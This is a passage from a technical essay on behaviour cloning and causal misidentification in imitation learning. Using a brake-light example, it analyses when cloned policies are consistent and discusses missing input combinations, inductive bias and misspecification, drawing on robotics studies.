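The light alone is confounded with braking, but the full input vector is not. De Haan and colleagues call $Z^t$ a confounder to describe the pattern in the first two rows. Spencer and colleagues apply Pearl's criterion to the whole state, as in the last four rows. Both descriptions are correct, so this part of the dispute is about terminology.

But de Haan and colleagues write what a robust policy needs as $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, where $X^t$ is the whole input vector. The last four rows are the relevant ones for that quantity, and cloning has the right target.

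"Copy the light" is a bad answer even to the observational question, because it contradicts the recordings in the two rare rows where the obstacle and the light don't match.

Confounding still helps explain the behaviour of a network that relies on the light. Such a network acts as if it had conditioned on the light alone, and in that case the observational and interventional distributions over actions differ.

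### What maximum likelihood recovers

Step 3 is standard statistics. Over the whole population of demonstrations, the average logarithmic loss of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi(a \mid x)] = H + \sum_x P(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $H$ is a constant that measures how unpredictable the expert is. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the expert's at input $x$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. So the loss is smallest when the policy matches the expert at every $x$ with $P(x) > 0$. If the candidate set contains such a policy and is not too large, the average loss on the recordings converges to the population loss, and cloning converges to such a policy.

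Each condition in the argument corresponds to part of this formula. Unlimited data makes the average over recordings equal to the population average. Realizability allows every KL term to reach zero. Full support makes every weight $P(x)$ positive; if a weight is zero, the loss does not constrain the policy at that input.

In the braking example, "copy the light" and "follow the obstacle" disagree on 1% of steps, so the chance that 1,000 recorded steps contain no disagreement is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. A learner that picks whichever of these two rules fits the data better will almost certainly choose "follow the obstacle".

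Training must also find the best-fitting policy, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Spencer and colleagues do not list this requirement separately in their diagnosis, but elsewhere in the paper they group optimisation limits with the other reasons a learner may be unable to reach the expert's policy.

### A theorem from causal inference

For support, Spencer and colleagues cite *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020), which studies when a learner can imitate an expert. The citation is well chosen because the paper comes from the causal side of the field.

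Let $Y$ be the outcome that matters, such as whether the trip was safe. The learner never sees $Y$. The expert's performance is imitable if the observed data determine a policy under which $Y$ has the same distribution as under the expert, in every causal model with the given diagram. Theorem 1 gives two conditions that together guarantee this:

- Every direct cause of the expert's action is among the inputs that the policy may use.
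- No hidden variable influences both the expert's action and another variable in the diagram.

The imitating policy is then $\pi(a \mid x) = P(a \mid x_{pa})$. To prove it, split the distribution of the outcome into three factors:

$$P(y) = \sum_{a,\,x_{pa}} P(x_{pa})\; P(a \mid x_{pa})\; P(y \mid do(a), x_{pa})$$

The split is valid because, with all the causes of an action held fixed, the outcome's dependence on that action is entirely causal. (Schulte and Poupart prove this as a lemma.) The middle factor is the expert's behaviour. The imitating policy is equal to it, so replacing one with the other leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged.

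Applying the formula for the policy doesn't require knowing which inputs are causes. Under the two conditions, $P(a \mid x_{pa})$ equals $P(a \mid x)$, so cloning on all the inputs gives the same policy. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a causal justification of behaviour cloning.

However, the theorem covers only a single decision. The factor $P(x_{pa})$ is the same for expert and imitator because the inputs come before the only action. In driving, the policy's earlier actions influence its later inputs, so this factor can differ between the two. Extending the result to many steps requires a further argument, given later in this section. The theorem also assumes that the data distribution is known exactly, so it implies nothing about how well cloning does with 300 samples.

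Spencer and colleagues quote an informal version of the theorem, that a learner who shares the expert's policy space can always imitate the expert. This version omits the condition about hidden common causes. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Zhang and colleagues also give an exact test, the π-backdoor criterion, for learners who lack some of the expert's inputs.

### The concession about hidden causes

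Spencer and colleagues accept that their argument fails if there is an unobserved confounder. They write that cloning can then perform poorly even with infinite data, and they credit de Haan and colleagues with noting this.

A small example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows why. A robot chooses once between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered route, which succeeds three times in four. Nobody observes the wind. The expert chooses by the robot's orientation, which has nothing to do with the wind. The learner cannot see the orientation but has a compass, which the wind deflects.

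The demonstrations have full support, and with a single decision there is no feedback. Yet under the same wind conditions as in training, a policy that matches $P(a \mid x)$ exactly succeeds 72.1% of the time, compared with 75% for the expert. The compass makes the learner take the exposed route more often when it is windy. If strong wind becomes more common, the policy's success rate drops to 51.7% and the expert's to 58.3%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the policy already fits the data perfectly.

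This limits the consistency argument, but the 2019 paper was not about this case. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022), which has de Haan as a joint first author, describes the 2019 paper as assuming a fully observed state. It also cites Spencer and colleagues as discussing the same problem under a different name. Zhang and colleagues classify the 2019 paper the same way. Tagor and colleagues also accept that, without unobserved confounders, standard imitation learning can recover the expert's policy from enough demonstrations. So the two camps agree on the main premise and on what follows from it with unlimited data.

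They agree less on vocabulary. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, count missing inputs as one kind of model misspecification. Choudhury and Bagnell co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 one. In their later usage, "finite data or misspecification" also covers hidden causes. That makes the diagnosis much harder to disagree with but less informative, because it groups together problems with quite different remedies, such as collecting data, enlarging the network and adding a sensor.

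### Matching the expert and answering every question

"Consistent" can mean that the policy ends up performing like the expert, or that it ends up giving the right answer for every possible input. Only the second needs full support.

Start with performance. Suppose that a policy's held-out error is exactly zero over the whole population of demonstrations. (If the expert acts at random, read this as matching the expert's action probabilities at every input that the expert meets.) Suppose also that nothing is hidden and that the starting states and the dynamics are the same in deployment. Then the policy's runs have exactly the same distribution as the expert's. The proof is by induction over time steps:

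- The first input does not depend on who is driving, so its distribution is the same for both.
- Assume that the run up to the input at step $t$ has the same distribution for both. Then the policy meets only inputs that the expert also meets at that step. It matches the expert on all of these, so the run up to and including the action at step $t$ also has the same distribution.
- The next input depends on the current input and action in the same way for both drivers. So the run up to the input at step $t+1$ has the same distribution, and the argument repeats.

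The proof does not rely on full support. The policy only encounters inputs that the expert also encounters, so its behaviour on any other input doesn't matter.

The condition that nothing is hidden matters in the last step, since otherwise the expert's action could carry information about what happens next. (If the policy predicts every single action with certainty and is never wrong, one can drop the condition, because a hidden variable then has no influence on the action beyond what the inputs already reveal.)

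In a variant of the braking example, the obstacle never switches during a run. Half the runs have an obstacle and half have none, and the light starts out as the expert would have left it, so the two rows where obstacle and light disagree never occur. "Copy the light" now has zero held-out error on any amount of data, and it drives perfectly. When there is an obstacle, the light is on, so the car brakes, which keeps the light on.

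A policy that brakes when the light is on still behaves wrongly under interventions. If a mechanic wires the light permanently on, the car brakes on an empty road. If a run starts with an obstacle ahead and the light off, the car never brakes. No amount of demonstration data can rule this policy out, because an expert who braked in response to the light would produce the same recordings.

The same reasoning applies to any missing combination of inputs. Two experts who differ only on that combination generate identical data, so no method can be consistent for both. Recovering $P(a \mid do(x))$ for every $x$ therefore needs full support, unless the candidate set is restricted enough that the observed cases determine the missing ones. If it contains only "follow the obstacle" and "always brake", for example, the recordings are enough to tell them apart.

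The case against de Haan and colleagues requires only the result about performance, because they define causal misidentification as a way for cloned policies to fail, and a policy whose runs match the expert's has not failed. Spencer and colleagues assume full support in this argument, but they did not need to. Later in their paper, when they discuss an expert that the learner can represent, they recommend driving the error to zero and do not mention support.

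Full support becomes necessary if the standard is what de Haan and colleagues call maximal robustness. Their Proposition 1 uses the same standard, with the two models agreeing for all $x$. By that standard, they are right that a perfect score on demonstrations does not establish that a policy relies on the right causes. In the frozen obstacle example, the policy relies on the wrong ones, but it goes wrong only if something other than its own driving changes the light, the starting state or the dynamics.

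Real policies have small, nonzero errors, but for a task of fixed length, the classical bound $T^2\varepsilon$ still goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, again without requiring full support. However, $\varepsilon$ may need to be very small. For the bound to guarantee at most one extra mistake in 1,000 steps, the held-out error must be no more than one in a million.

### How the error depends on the length of the task

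The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound loses information by starting from an error rate per step. Foster and colleagues avoid this loss by bounding the chance that the policy and expert disagree *at least once* in a run. For a deterministic expert, this chance is the same whether the policy or the expert chooses the actions, because until they first disagree, they take the same actions and so see the same inputs.

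"Copy the light" illustrates the symmetry. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63.4%, whether the expert or the policy drives. But the average number of disagreements is 1 when the expert drives and 28.7 when the policy does. So a low chance of any error in a whole run with the expert driving also holds in deployment, although a low error per step may not.

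Let $R$ be the largest possible total cost of a run. The extra cost of a policy is then at most $R$ times the chance that it ever disagrees. Maximum likelihood on $n$ recorded runs makes that chance small, because minimising the total logarithmic loss is the same as estimating the distribution of the expert's runs. The resulting bound for a deterministic expert in the candidate set $\Pi$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, is

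$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Neither full support nor the density ratio appears in it. In effect the bound is the induction proof above with numbers attached.

The formula overestimates how much data easy problems need. With the three candidate rules from the braking example, runs of 100 steps and 95% confidence, it requires about 3,800 runs to guarantee less than one extra mistake per run. In practice, three runs would rule out "copy the light" with 95% probability.

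Foster and colleagues' upper bounds depend heavily on whether the policy uses one rule throughout or a separate rule for each time step. The bounds below assume costs of up to 1 per step, so that $R = T$, and leave out constants and minor factors. $K$ is the number of candidate policies, or of candidate rules per step where the rules are separate.

| Expert | Policy | Extra cost | Runs needed for a fixed extra cost |
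|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One shared rule | $T\log K/n$ | grows as $T$ |
| Deterministic | Separate rule for each step | $T^2\log K/n$ | grows as $T^2$ |
| Random | One shared rule | $T\sqrt{\log K/n}$ | grows as $T^2$ |

Nearly all practical systems use the same network at every step, so the first and third rows are the relevant ones. Foster and colleagues also prove that, for any number of runs and any task length, there is a task with a deterministic expert on which every method does worse than the expert by at least order $T/n$. This bound applies even to methods that can query the expert throughout training, and even when the learner can recover from any single mistake with little loss. So in the realizable case, DAgger has no general advantage over cloning when the same rule is used at every step.

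That is good evidence for Spencer and colleagues' position. If cloning had the wrong target, being able to intervene should help even with a good candidate set, but in the worst case it doesn't. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues also found that longer tasks did not make cloning worse when total reward was scaled to a fixed range. They still expect the instabilities reported by other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, to be real, and suggest that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

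Later work has found several settings where these positive results fail, including when realizability does not hold. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) constructs cases without realizability in which the error of log-loss cloning, relative to the best available policy, grows with the length of the task, however much data there is.

Another is noise in the demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose recorded action at each step is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$, and a learner that must match the expert without the noise. The learner observes every input, the candidate set contains the noise-free expert, and in the main result the learner is also given the noise distribution. The number of runs needed for cloning still grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$.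 With 1% noise, that factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps.

This is probably because runs without any noise become exponentially rare, so the recordings contain little about what the clean expert does late in a run. Querying the noisy expert in the learner's own states reduces the growth to a polynomial in $T$. Cloning is still consistent here, but that would be of little practical help on a long task.

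Continuous actions cause a different difficulty. A learned steering angle never exactly equals the expert's, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a run is always 1, and the argument about whole runs is no longer useful. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises the research as showing that imitating a deterministic expert with continuous actions and deterministic dynamics is hard and cannot be done with the 0–1 or logarithmic loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds on the error for this kind of problem that hold even if each demonstration is infinitely long.

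## Too little data, and combinations that never occur

Consistency is a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited recordings. Spencer and colleagues give finite data as one of their two explanations for the failure of a cloned policy. It is a good explanation if the inputs that would expose a bad rule are rare. If those inputs never occur, more data of the same kind does not help, and the failure needs another explanation.

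### How much driving is enough?

In the braking example, "copy the light" and "follow the obstacle" lead to different actions in only 1% of steps. Half of these steps have an obstacle with the light off, and half have an empty road with the light on.

If the training steps are independent draws from a large pool of driving, the chance that $n$ steps include no obstacle with the light off is $0.995^n$, and the chance that they include no telling step of either kind is $0.99^n$.

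| Recorded steps | No obstacle with the light off | No telling step at all | At least one of the two kinds missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.00004 | 0.013 |

Which column matters depends on the rules the learner can choose from. If it only chooses between "copy the light" and "follow the obstacle", one step where the light and the obstacle disagree is enough. But a network can also represent "brake only if there is an obstacle *and* the light is on", and only a step with an obstacle and the light off can rule that out. This rule is dangerous because once the car stops braking, the light goes off and the car never brakes again.

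The independence assumption is a little pessimistic for one continuous drive. Obstacles appear and disappear in turn, so the two kinds of telling step alternate. The chance of never seeing an obstacle with the light off is then $0.99^n + 0.005\,n\,0.99^{n-1}$, which is 0.27 for 200 steps and 0.0003 for 1,000.

Counting frames can also make a recording look more informative than it is. Filming the same drive at ten times the frame rate produces ten times as many frames but doesn't add any telling ones, because obstacles don't appear any more often. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) similarly argues that when successive actions in demonstrations are strongly correlated, only a tiny fraction of the data is important. An engineer can give those steps more weight in the loss. In the braking example, a weight of 99 would make the telling steps count as much as all the others together,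 but weighting can't help if the recording has no telling steps.

### When both rules fit perfectly

If no step in the data distinguishes the two rules, both have zero training error. The choice then depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others. A preference for fewer inputs doesn't decide between them, because each rule uses exactly one.

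The bias is easy to calculate for a logistic model with only two inputs. The obstacle input $x_o$ is 1 when there is an obstacle and −1 when there is none. The light input $x_l$ is $k$ when the light is on and $-k$ when it is off, so $k$ measures how strongly the light stands out. The model brakes when $w_o x_o + w_l x_l$ is positive, and training starts with both weights at zero.

In the training data the two inputs always have the same sign. Every gradient step therefore changes $w_l$ by $k$ times as much as $w_o$, and $w_l = k\,w_o$ throughout training. When the car later meets an obstacle with the light off, the score is

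$$w_o \cdot 1 + k\,w_o \cdot (-k) = w_o(1-k^2)$$

Since $w_o$ is positive, the car brakes if $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$ but fails to brake if $k = 2$, even though the recorded events are the same in both cases. The size of the light signal determines the rule, but it has nothing to do with what caused the driver's action.

A few telling steps don't immediately reverse this. With $k = 2$ and 1% telling steps, the first gradient step changes $w_l$ 1.96 times as much as $w_o$, so the model still follows the light. Longer training corrects this, because errors on the telling steps come to dominate the remaining loss. So a policy can rely on the light because training stopped too early, even though its data contain evidence against doing so.

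In real images the bias probably favours the light, because it always appears in the same place and colour, whereas obstacles come in many shapes.

### A light that shows the current decision

Now suppose the recorder saves each frame just after the driver acts. The light in the frame then shows the driver's current decision instead of the previous one.

| Obstacle | Light | Share of demonstrations | "Follow the obstacle" | "Copy the light" |
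|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | on | 0.5 | brake | brake |
| absent | off | 0.5 | do not brake | do not brake |
| present | off | 0 | brake | do not brake |
| absent | on | 0 | do not brake | brake |

The combinations that would distinguish the two rules never occur in the data, so both have zero held-out error whether there are a thousand steps or a billion. When the policy drives, it needs its input before it acts, so the light still shows the previous action. "Copy the light" therefore gets stuck repeating that action, as before, and is wrong half the time in the long run.

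This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that a policy with zero held-out error drives exactly like the expert. That proof assumes that inputs arise in the same way in the demonstrations and in deployment, but here the timing of the frame differs between the two. Missing combinations cause errors only if they occur in deployment. In the frozen-obstacle variant, the informative combinations were also missing from the demonstrations, but they never occurred when the "copy the light" policy drove.

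De Haan and colleagues' workshop paper claims that correlates are indistinguishable from true causes, which is exactly true in this version of the example. Spencer and colleagues exclude this version by assuming full support. The problem here is not a shortage of data, because more recordings don't help, or misspecification, because the candidate set contains the expert's rule.

The density ratio also shows the difference. In the original example, an obstacle with the light off occurs 50 times as often under "copy the light" as under the expert (0.25 against 0.005). In the new version it never occurs under the expert, so the ratio is infinite, and a bound that multiplies held-out error by this ratio gives no guarantee.

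The problem gets worse if the driver's foot slips on 1% of steps, so that the car does the opposite of what the obstacle calls for, and the light shows what the car actually did. All four combinations of obstacle and light now occur. But "copy the light" still has zero error on the recordings, while "follow the obstacle" has an error of 1%, so more data makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule. Full support doesn't solve the problem here because the light is an effect of the action that the policy has to predict. The consistency argument requires the inputs to be independent of the driver's slips, and the light depends on them.

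For the driver who never slips, several methods could separate the rules, each by adding something the recordings lack. One could record a few minutes in a car with a dead bulb. Half of those steps would have an obstacle with the light off, and the first such step would rule out "copy the light". One could also let the policy drive and ask the expert for the right actions, as DAgger does. Or an engineer who knows that the light cannot cause the decision that switches it on could cover it up. This needs no new data, but it depends on the engineer's knowledge being correct.

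### Experiments that display the action on the screen

Both versions of the example appear in the literature, often under the same description. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) retells the brake-light story with the light on whenever the driver brakes, which is the version with missing combinations. Its Atari experiments instead display the previous action on the screen. The data then include the informative cases, which are the frames where the player changes action.

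The demonstrations come from 1,160 minutes of human play across 15 games. With the previous action shown on the screen, plain behaviour cloning scored lower in all 15, with a median drop of about a quarter. In Qbert the score fell from 8,646 to 3,597, but in Freeway only from 22.4 to 22.1. So a nuisance variable can lower scores substantially even when the data contain evidence against relying on it.

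More demonstrations should eventually help in this setting, as they did on some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* varied the number of demonstrations from 5 to 50 on eight Atari games that displayed the previous action. Across that range, a policy trained with randomly chosen objects hidden beat plain cloning. Hiding objects adds no demonstrations but changes the inductive bias by discouraging the policy from depending on any one object.

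Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, applied the same idea in CARLA, a driving simulator. They drew icons along the top of each camera image: a red circle for the brake light and arrows for the steering direction, with thicker arrows for more throttle. It matters a great deal whether these icons show the past or the current action. The caption to their illustration describes the throttle as "applied in the previous timestep" but does not give the timing of the brake and steering icons. Gong and colleagues present the icons as a strategy from earlier studies, which displayed previous actions. All the icons therefore probably show past actions, which would make this a case of rare combinations.

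Their method prompts a vision-language model to identify which objects in the scene matter for the driver's action. It turns the output into a map of important regions, and training penalises the policy network for strong responses elsewhere in the image. The demonstrations are 200 drives over ten routes, about 71 minutes in total. The table gives CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion, safety and efficiency.

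| Policy | Icons | Familiar routes | New routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | no | 47.8 | 12.2 |
| AutoFocus-IL | no | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| AutoFocus-IL | yes | 44.7 | 26.8 |

Gong and colleagues report that AutoFocus-IL also beat plain cloning when the icons were present. But it still scored about 18 points lower on familiar routes with the icons than without them, so the penalty reduced the policy's reliance on them without removing it. Since the method also helped considerably when there were no icons, much of its benefit must come from something other than ignoring them. The obvious candidate is that it compensates for a general shortage of data, as there were only 71 minutes of driving.

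We can't tell from this result whether the original fault was rarity or missing coverage, because the vision-language model's outside knowledge of what matters on the road would help in either case. Telling the two apart would require varying the amount of driving. Gong and colleagues varied the share of frames that had importance maps, but not the number of drives.

They also tested a real robot arm, with 100 demonstrations for each task. With plain cloning, the arm lifted a carrot in 5 of 10 attempts, and in 1 of 10 when the scene contained irrelevant objects. With AutoFocus-IL, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with or without those objects. This is weak evidence about causal misidentification, because the samples are small and irrelevant objects can hurt a policy even when they have no correlation with the demonstrator's actions.

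### Fewer demonstrations, better policy

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes an experiment in which discarding data worked, even though collecting more is the natural response if rare combinations are the problem. A robot arm has to take a book from a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally if it stands alone, but vertically if another book lies on top, so that the upper book doesn't fall. The background colour is irrelevant, but in the 120 demonstrations it correlates with the right motion.

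| Target book | Background | Right motion | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone | white | horizontal | 60 |
| under another book | white | vertical | 20 |
| under another book | dark | vertical | 40 |
| alone | dark | horizontal | 0 |

The rule "pull horizontally if the background is white" fits 100 of the 120 demonstrations, while "pull vertically if there is a book on top" fits all of them. One demonstration in six therefore distinguishes the two rules, a far larger share than the 1% of steps in the braking example. Yet the cloned policy succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials against a white background, and it often pulled horizontally despite the book on top.

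The remedy was to use 25 trial runs to estimate how much each demonstration had contributed to the policy's successes and failures, then drop the worst half. A policy trained on the remaining 60 demonstrations succeeded in 21 of 25 trials.

Dropping demonstrations can raise the share of informative ones, though it cannot add any. If one kept 20 demonstrations of each kind, horizontal and vertical pulls would be equally common against white, and a white background would no longer predict the motion. So the original recordings already contained the information that the policy needed, but the learner used it poorly. At 120 demonstrations, the mix mattered more than the amount, although cloning should still converge to the right rule with unlimited demonstrations in the same proportions.

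Choosing which demonstrations to drop is also open to causal mistakes. A rival method trained a classifier to distinguish states in failed runs from those in successful ones. The failures happened when a book was stacked on top, so the classifier appeared to associate failure with the stacked book rather than the background. Discarding demonstrations on that basis would have removed the informative cases and strengthened the correlation.

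The experiment also has no demonstration of a lone book against a dark background, a gap that no selection can fill. A policy that always pulls vertically when the background is dark therefore fits every dark demonstration. The trials all used a white background, so they could not have revealed this problem.

Agia's result fits the survey *Physical AI* (2026), which recommends checking data coverage when imitation fails. The survey adds that coverage alone is not enough, because demonstrations can contain errors and mix different operators' styles.

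### A robot that follows the camera angle

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, report a real case in which the training data lacked the combinations needed to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the camera viewpoint. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot policy that accepts written instructions, on two sets of demonstrations. One set paired viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave the robot instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C.

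"Follow the instruction" and "follow the viewpoint" both fit these demonstrations perfectly, and a million more demonstrations of the same two pairs would not change that. The experimenters create the new combination, not the policy's own behaviour, and an ordinary user might do the same by moving the camera.

In the large robot datasets that Xing and colleagues examined, images from different sources lie further apart than the written instructions do, as measured by features from standard pretrained networks. They attribute the policy's choice to this difference, arguing that networks learn the larger variation first, and support the argument with a gradient analysis of linear models. The policy relies on the light with $k = 2$ for the same reason.

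They also derive how strongly the relevant factor (here the instruction) and the irrelevant one (the viewpoint) correlate in a dataset made of two equal parts. Assume that the parts share no instructions and no viewpoints, and that the two factors are independent within each part. The viewpoint then reveals which part a demonstration comes from, which is one bit of information about the instruction, and nothing more. Let $h$ be the sum of four entropies, those of the instruction and the viewpoint within each part. Dividing the shared bit by the average entropy of the two factors over the whole dataset gives

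$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{h+4}$$

With one viewpoint and one instruction in each part, $h$ is zero and the correlation is 1, its maximum. With eight viewpoints and eight instructions in each part, all equally common, $h$ is 12 and the correlation falls to 0.25.

Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within each part weakens the shortcut. This is plausible as a claim about inductive bias, because a policy must then group eight viewpoints together to exploit the shortcut. But at 0.25 there is still no demonstration that pairs an instruction from one part with a viewpoint from the other. Only overlap between the parts supplies such demonstrations, and Xing and colleagues recommend overlap too. Where new data are unavailable, they alter the existing images to make the parts more alike, which relies on the causal assumption that the altered features should not affect the action.

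### A shortcut that "no amount of data removes"

Guo and colleagues make the strongest claim about data. They say that giving their small correcting network the large robot model's action creates a shortcut that "no amount of data removes". Their theorem establishes something different from the example of the light that shows the current decision, although the two sound alike.

Let $b$ be the large model's action and $h$ the human operator's. The network learns a correction $\Delta$ from the label $h - b$, and the robot carries out $f = b + \Delta$. Since

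$$\Delta - (h - b) = f - h$$

the training loss for the correction equals the loss for predicting the operator's action directly. If the network can represent every function of its inputs, each $\Delta$ corresponds to exactly one $f$, so the two problems have the same solutions. Say the large model turns a joint to 10 degrees and the operator chooses 12. The network can produce the label, 2, by working out 12 from the camera images and subtracting the 10 it receives as input. The robot then turns the joint to 12 degrees, as the operator would.

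This equivalence holds for every training set, so more data doesn't remove it. But more data with good coverage still brings the network closer to the operator's action. In the braking example without coverage, even unlimited data can't rule out a rule that gives wrong answers on the road.

The theorem doesn't explain why withholding the large model's action helps, either. Guo and colleagues define that action as a function of the images, the robot's state and the instruction. For a fixed instruction, a network that can represent every function of the images and the state can compute the large model's action, so the same proof works without the extra input. The two designs are therefore equivalent with unlimited capacity. Any difference between them must come from the limits of the network, its training or its data, and Guo and colleagues also explain it this way.

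The practical effect was large. A simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target isolates the effect of the input. The socket-insertion comparison doesn't, because its 10.0% success rate is for the large model with no correction.

| System | Success rate | Overlap of pad and target |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With correction, large model's action as input | 40.0% | 50.9% |
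| With correction, that input withheld | 95.0% | 80.4% |

With the extra input, the robot succeeded less often than with no correction, but it covered the target better on average. In many failures it hovered over the target, making small adjustments until time ran out. The ablations changed the network's inputs, its labels and the way it combines cameras, but not the number of takeovers, so they don't test whether more data would close the gap. Withholding the input is good engineering, but it supports Spencer and colleagues as evidence in this dispute.

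### Does scale remove the problem?

More data of the same kind helps only in proportion to how often it includes cases that distinguish the true cause from its correlates. If one episode in a thousand is such a case, a dataset of 1,000 episodes contains about one, and a dataset of a million contains about a thousand. If such cases never occur, adding more episodes of the same kind doesn't help.

Large datasets can therefore be less informative than their size suggests. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, has over a million episodes, but Xing and colleagues found that its parts barely overlap visually because each laboratory filmed its own tasks in its own rooms. When they instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different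 part of the collection.

The hope that scale will help rests more on what a large model learns outside the driving data. Ordinary text explains that brake lights come on because somebody brakes. A model that has learned this might ignore the light even if the light and the obstacle always appear together in the driving records. Another argument is that a model with limited capacity must compress increasingly varied data. A shortcut that works in only a small part of the data then uses up capacity as a special case, while the true rule remains useful throughout. In both arguments scale changes the inductive bias, but neither guarantees the right answer on combinations missing from the data.

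A model can also contain causal knowledge that its actions don't reflect. π0 includes a pretrained vision-language model, yet its actions still depended on the camera angle. Agia found that π0 could not reliably tie a knot or tuck away a box after further training on all the available demonstrations, but did much better after training on a selected subset. The problems in those two datasets were sloppy demonstrations and a fragile strategy rather than a misleading background, so the results show only that pretraining did not make up for badly chosen data.

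Further training in deployment can expose the policy to the missing combinations. But this only helps with correlations that don't hold in the new situations. If the new data contain a different shortcut, the policy can learn that instead.

The most encouraging result for scale comes from a model that did not learn the task by cloning. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, control of a simulated robot to put a mug in a microwave, with unfamiliar camera angles and starting positions. They chose the task because π0.5, a successor to π0, did badly on it even after training. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time without correction, and 99.6% once its prompt included descriptions of where a human operator had taken over. Often two or three takeovers were enough to stop a given type of failure. A model with that much prior knowledge seems to need very few informative examples,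 though the operator still had to provide them.

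## When the learner cannot represent the expert

More data will lead the learner to drop a bad rule only if it can represent a better one. If it cannot represent the expert's policy, a nuisance variable can remain the best available predictor of the expert's action, however much data it has. This is the other half of Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, separate misspecification from two other sources of error, an imperfect search among the candidate policies and a limited number of demonstrations. A better algorithm or more computation can't reduce it. They expect it to be common in robotics. A humanoid robot has a different body from the person it copies, and wear makes even two robots of the same model move slightly differently. (They also count inputs that the expert has and the learner lacks.)

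### Two signals and a light

Suppose the driver watches two signals and brakes when exactly one of them is on. At each step there is a 2% chance that both signals are redrawn, each on or off with equal probability. A redraw changes the driver's action half the time, so the action changes on 1% of steps, as in the basic braking example. The light again shows the previous action.

The learner sees both signals and the light, but it can only add up a weight for each input that is on and brake if the total exceeds a threshold. No such rule matches the driver's. Turning on one signal makes the driver brake if the other is off and stop braking if the other is on, but if it raises the learner's total in the first case, it also raises it in the second.

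One of the best rules available gives each signal a weight of 1 and the light a weight of 2, and brakes if the total exceeds 2, so it brakes if the light and at least one signal are on.

| Signals | Light | Expert | Rule | Share of steps, expert driving | Share in the long run, rule driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one on | on | brake | brake | 0.495 | 0 |
| both off | off | do not brake | do not brake | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
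| both on | off | do not brake | do not brake | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| exactly one on | off | brake | **do not brake** | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| both on | on | do not brake | **brake** | 0.0025 | 0 |
| both off | on | do not brake | do not brake | 0.0025 | 0 |

The rule is wrong in the two rows in bold, so its held-out error is 0.005 + 0.0025, or 0.75%. No threshold rule does better. The "exactly one on, light off" row covers two combinations, so there are four rare combinations, each with a share of 0.0025. A rule that gets the common combinations right can get at most one of these four right. To get two right, it would have to count the same signal towards braking in one case and against it in another.

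On the road, this rule never brakes when the light is off, and the light stays off as long as the car doesn't brake. If a run starts with the car braking, each step has a 0.5% chance (0.02 × 0.25) that both signals turn off, after which the car never brakes again. The expert would brake on half of all steps, so never braking is wrong half the time. The other three rules with a held-out error of 0.75% also get stuck, one not braking and two braking.

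Without the light, the four combinations of signals are equally common, and a threshold rule can get three of them right. Its error is therefore 25% on the recordings, and it stays 25% on the road because the signals don't depend on who is driving.

| Learner | Held-out error | Deployed error |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, signals only | 25% | 25% |
| Threshold rule, signals and light | 0.75% | 50% |
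| Able to represent the expert, signals and light | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, adding an input lowers the held-out error but makes the driving worse, which is the symptom de Haan and colleagues describe. But no variables are hidden, the data are unlimited, and all eight combinations of inputs occur. The driver ignores the light whoever sets it, so $P(a \mid x)$ and $P(a \mid do(x))$ agree for the full set of inputs. Cloning therefore targets the right distribution, but the learner can't represent it.

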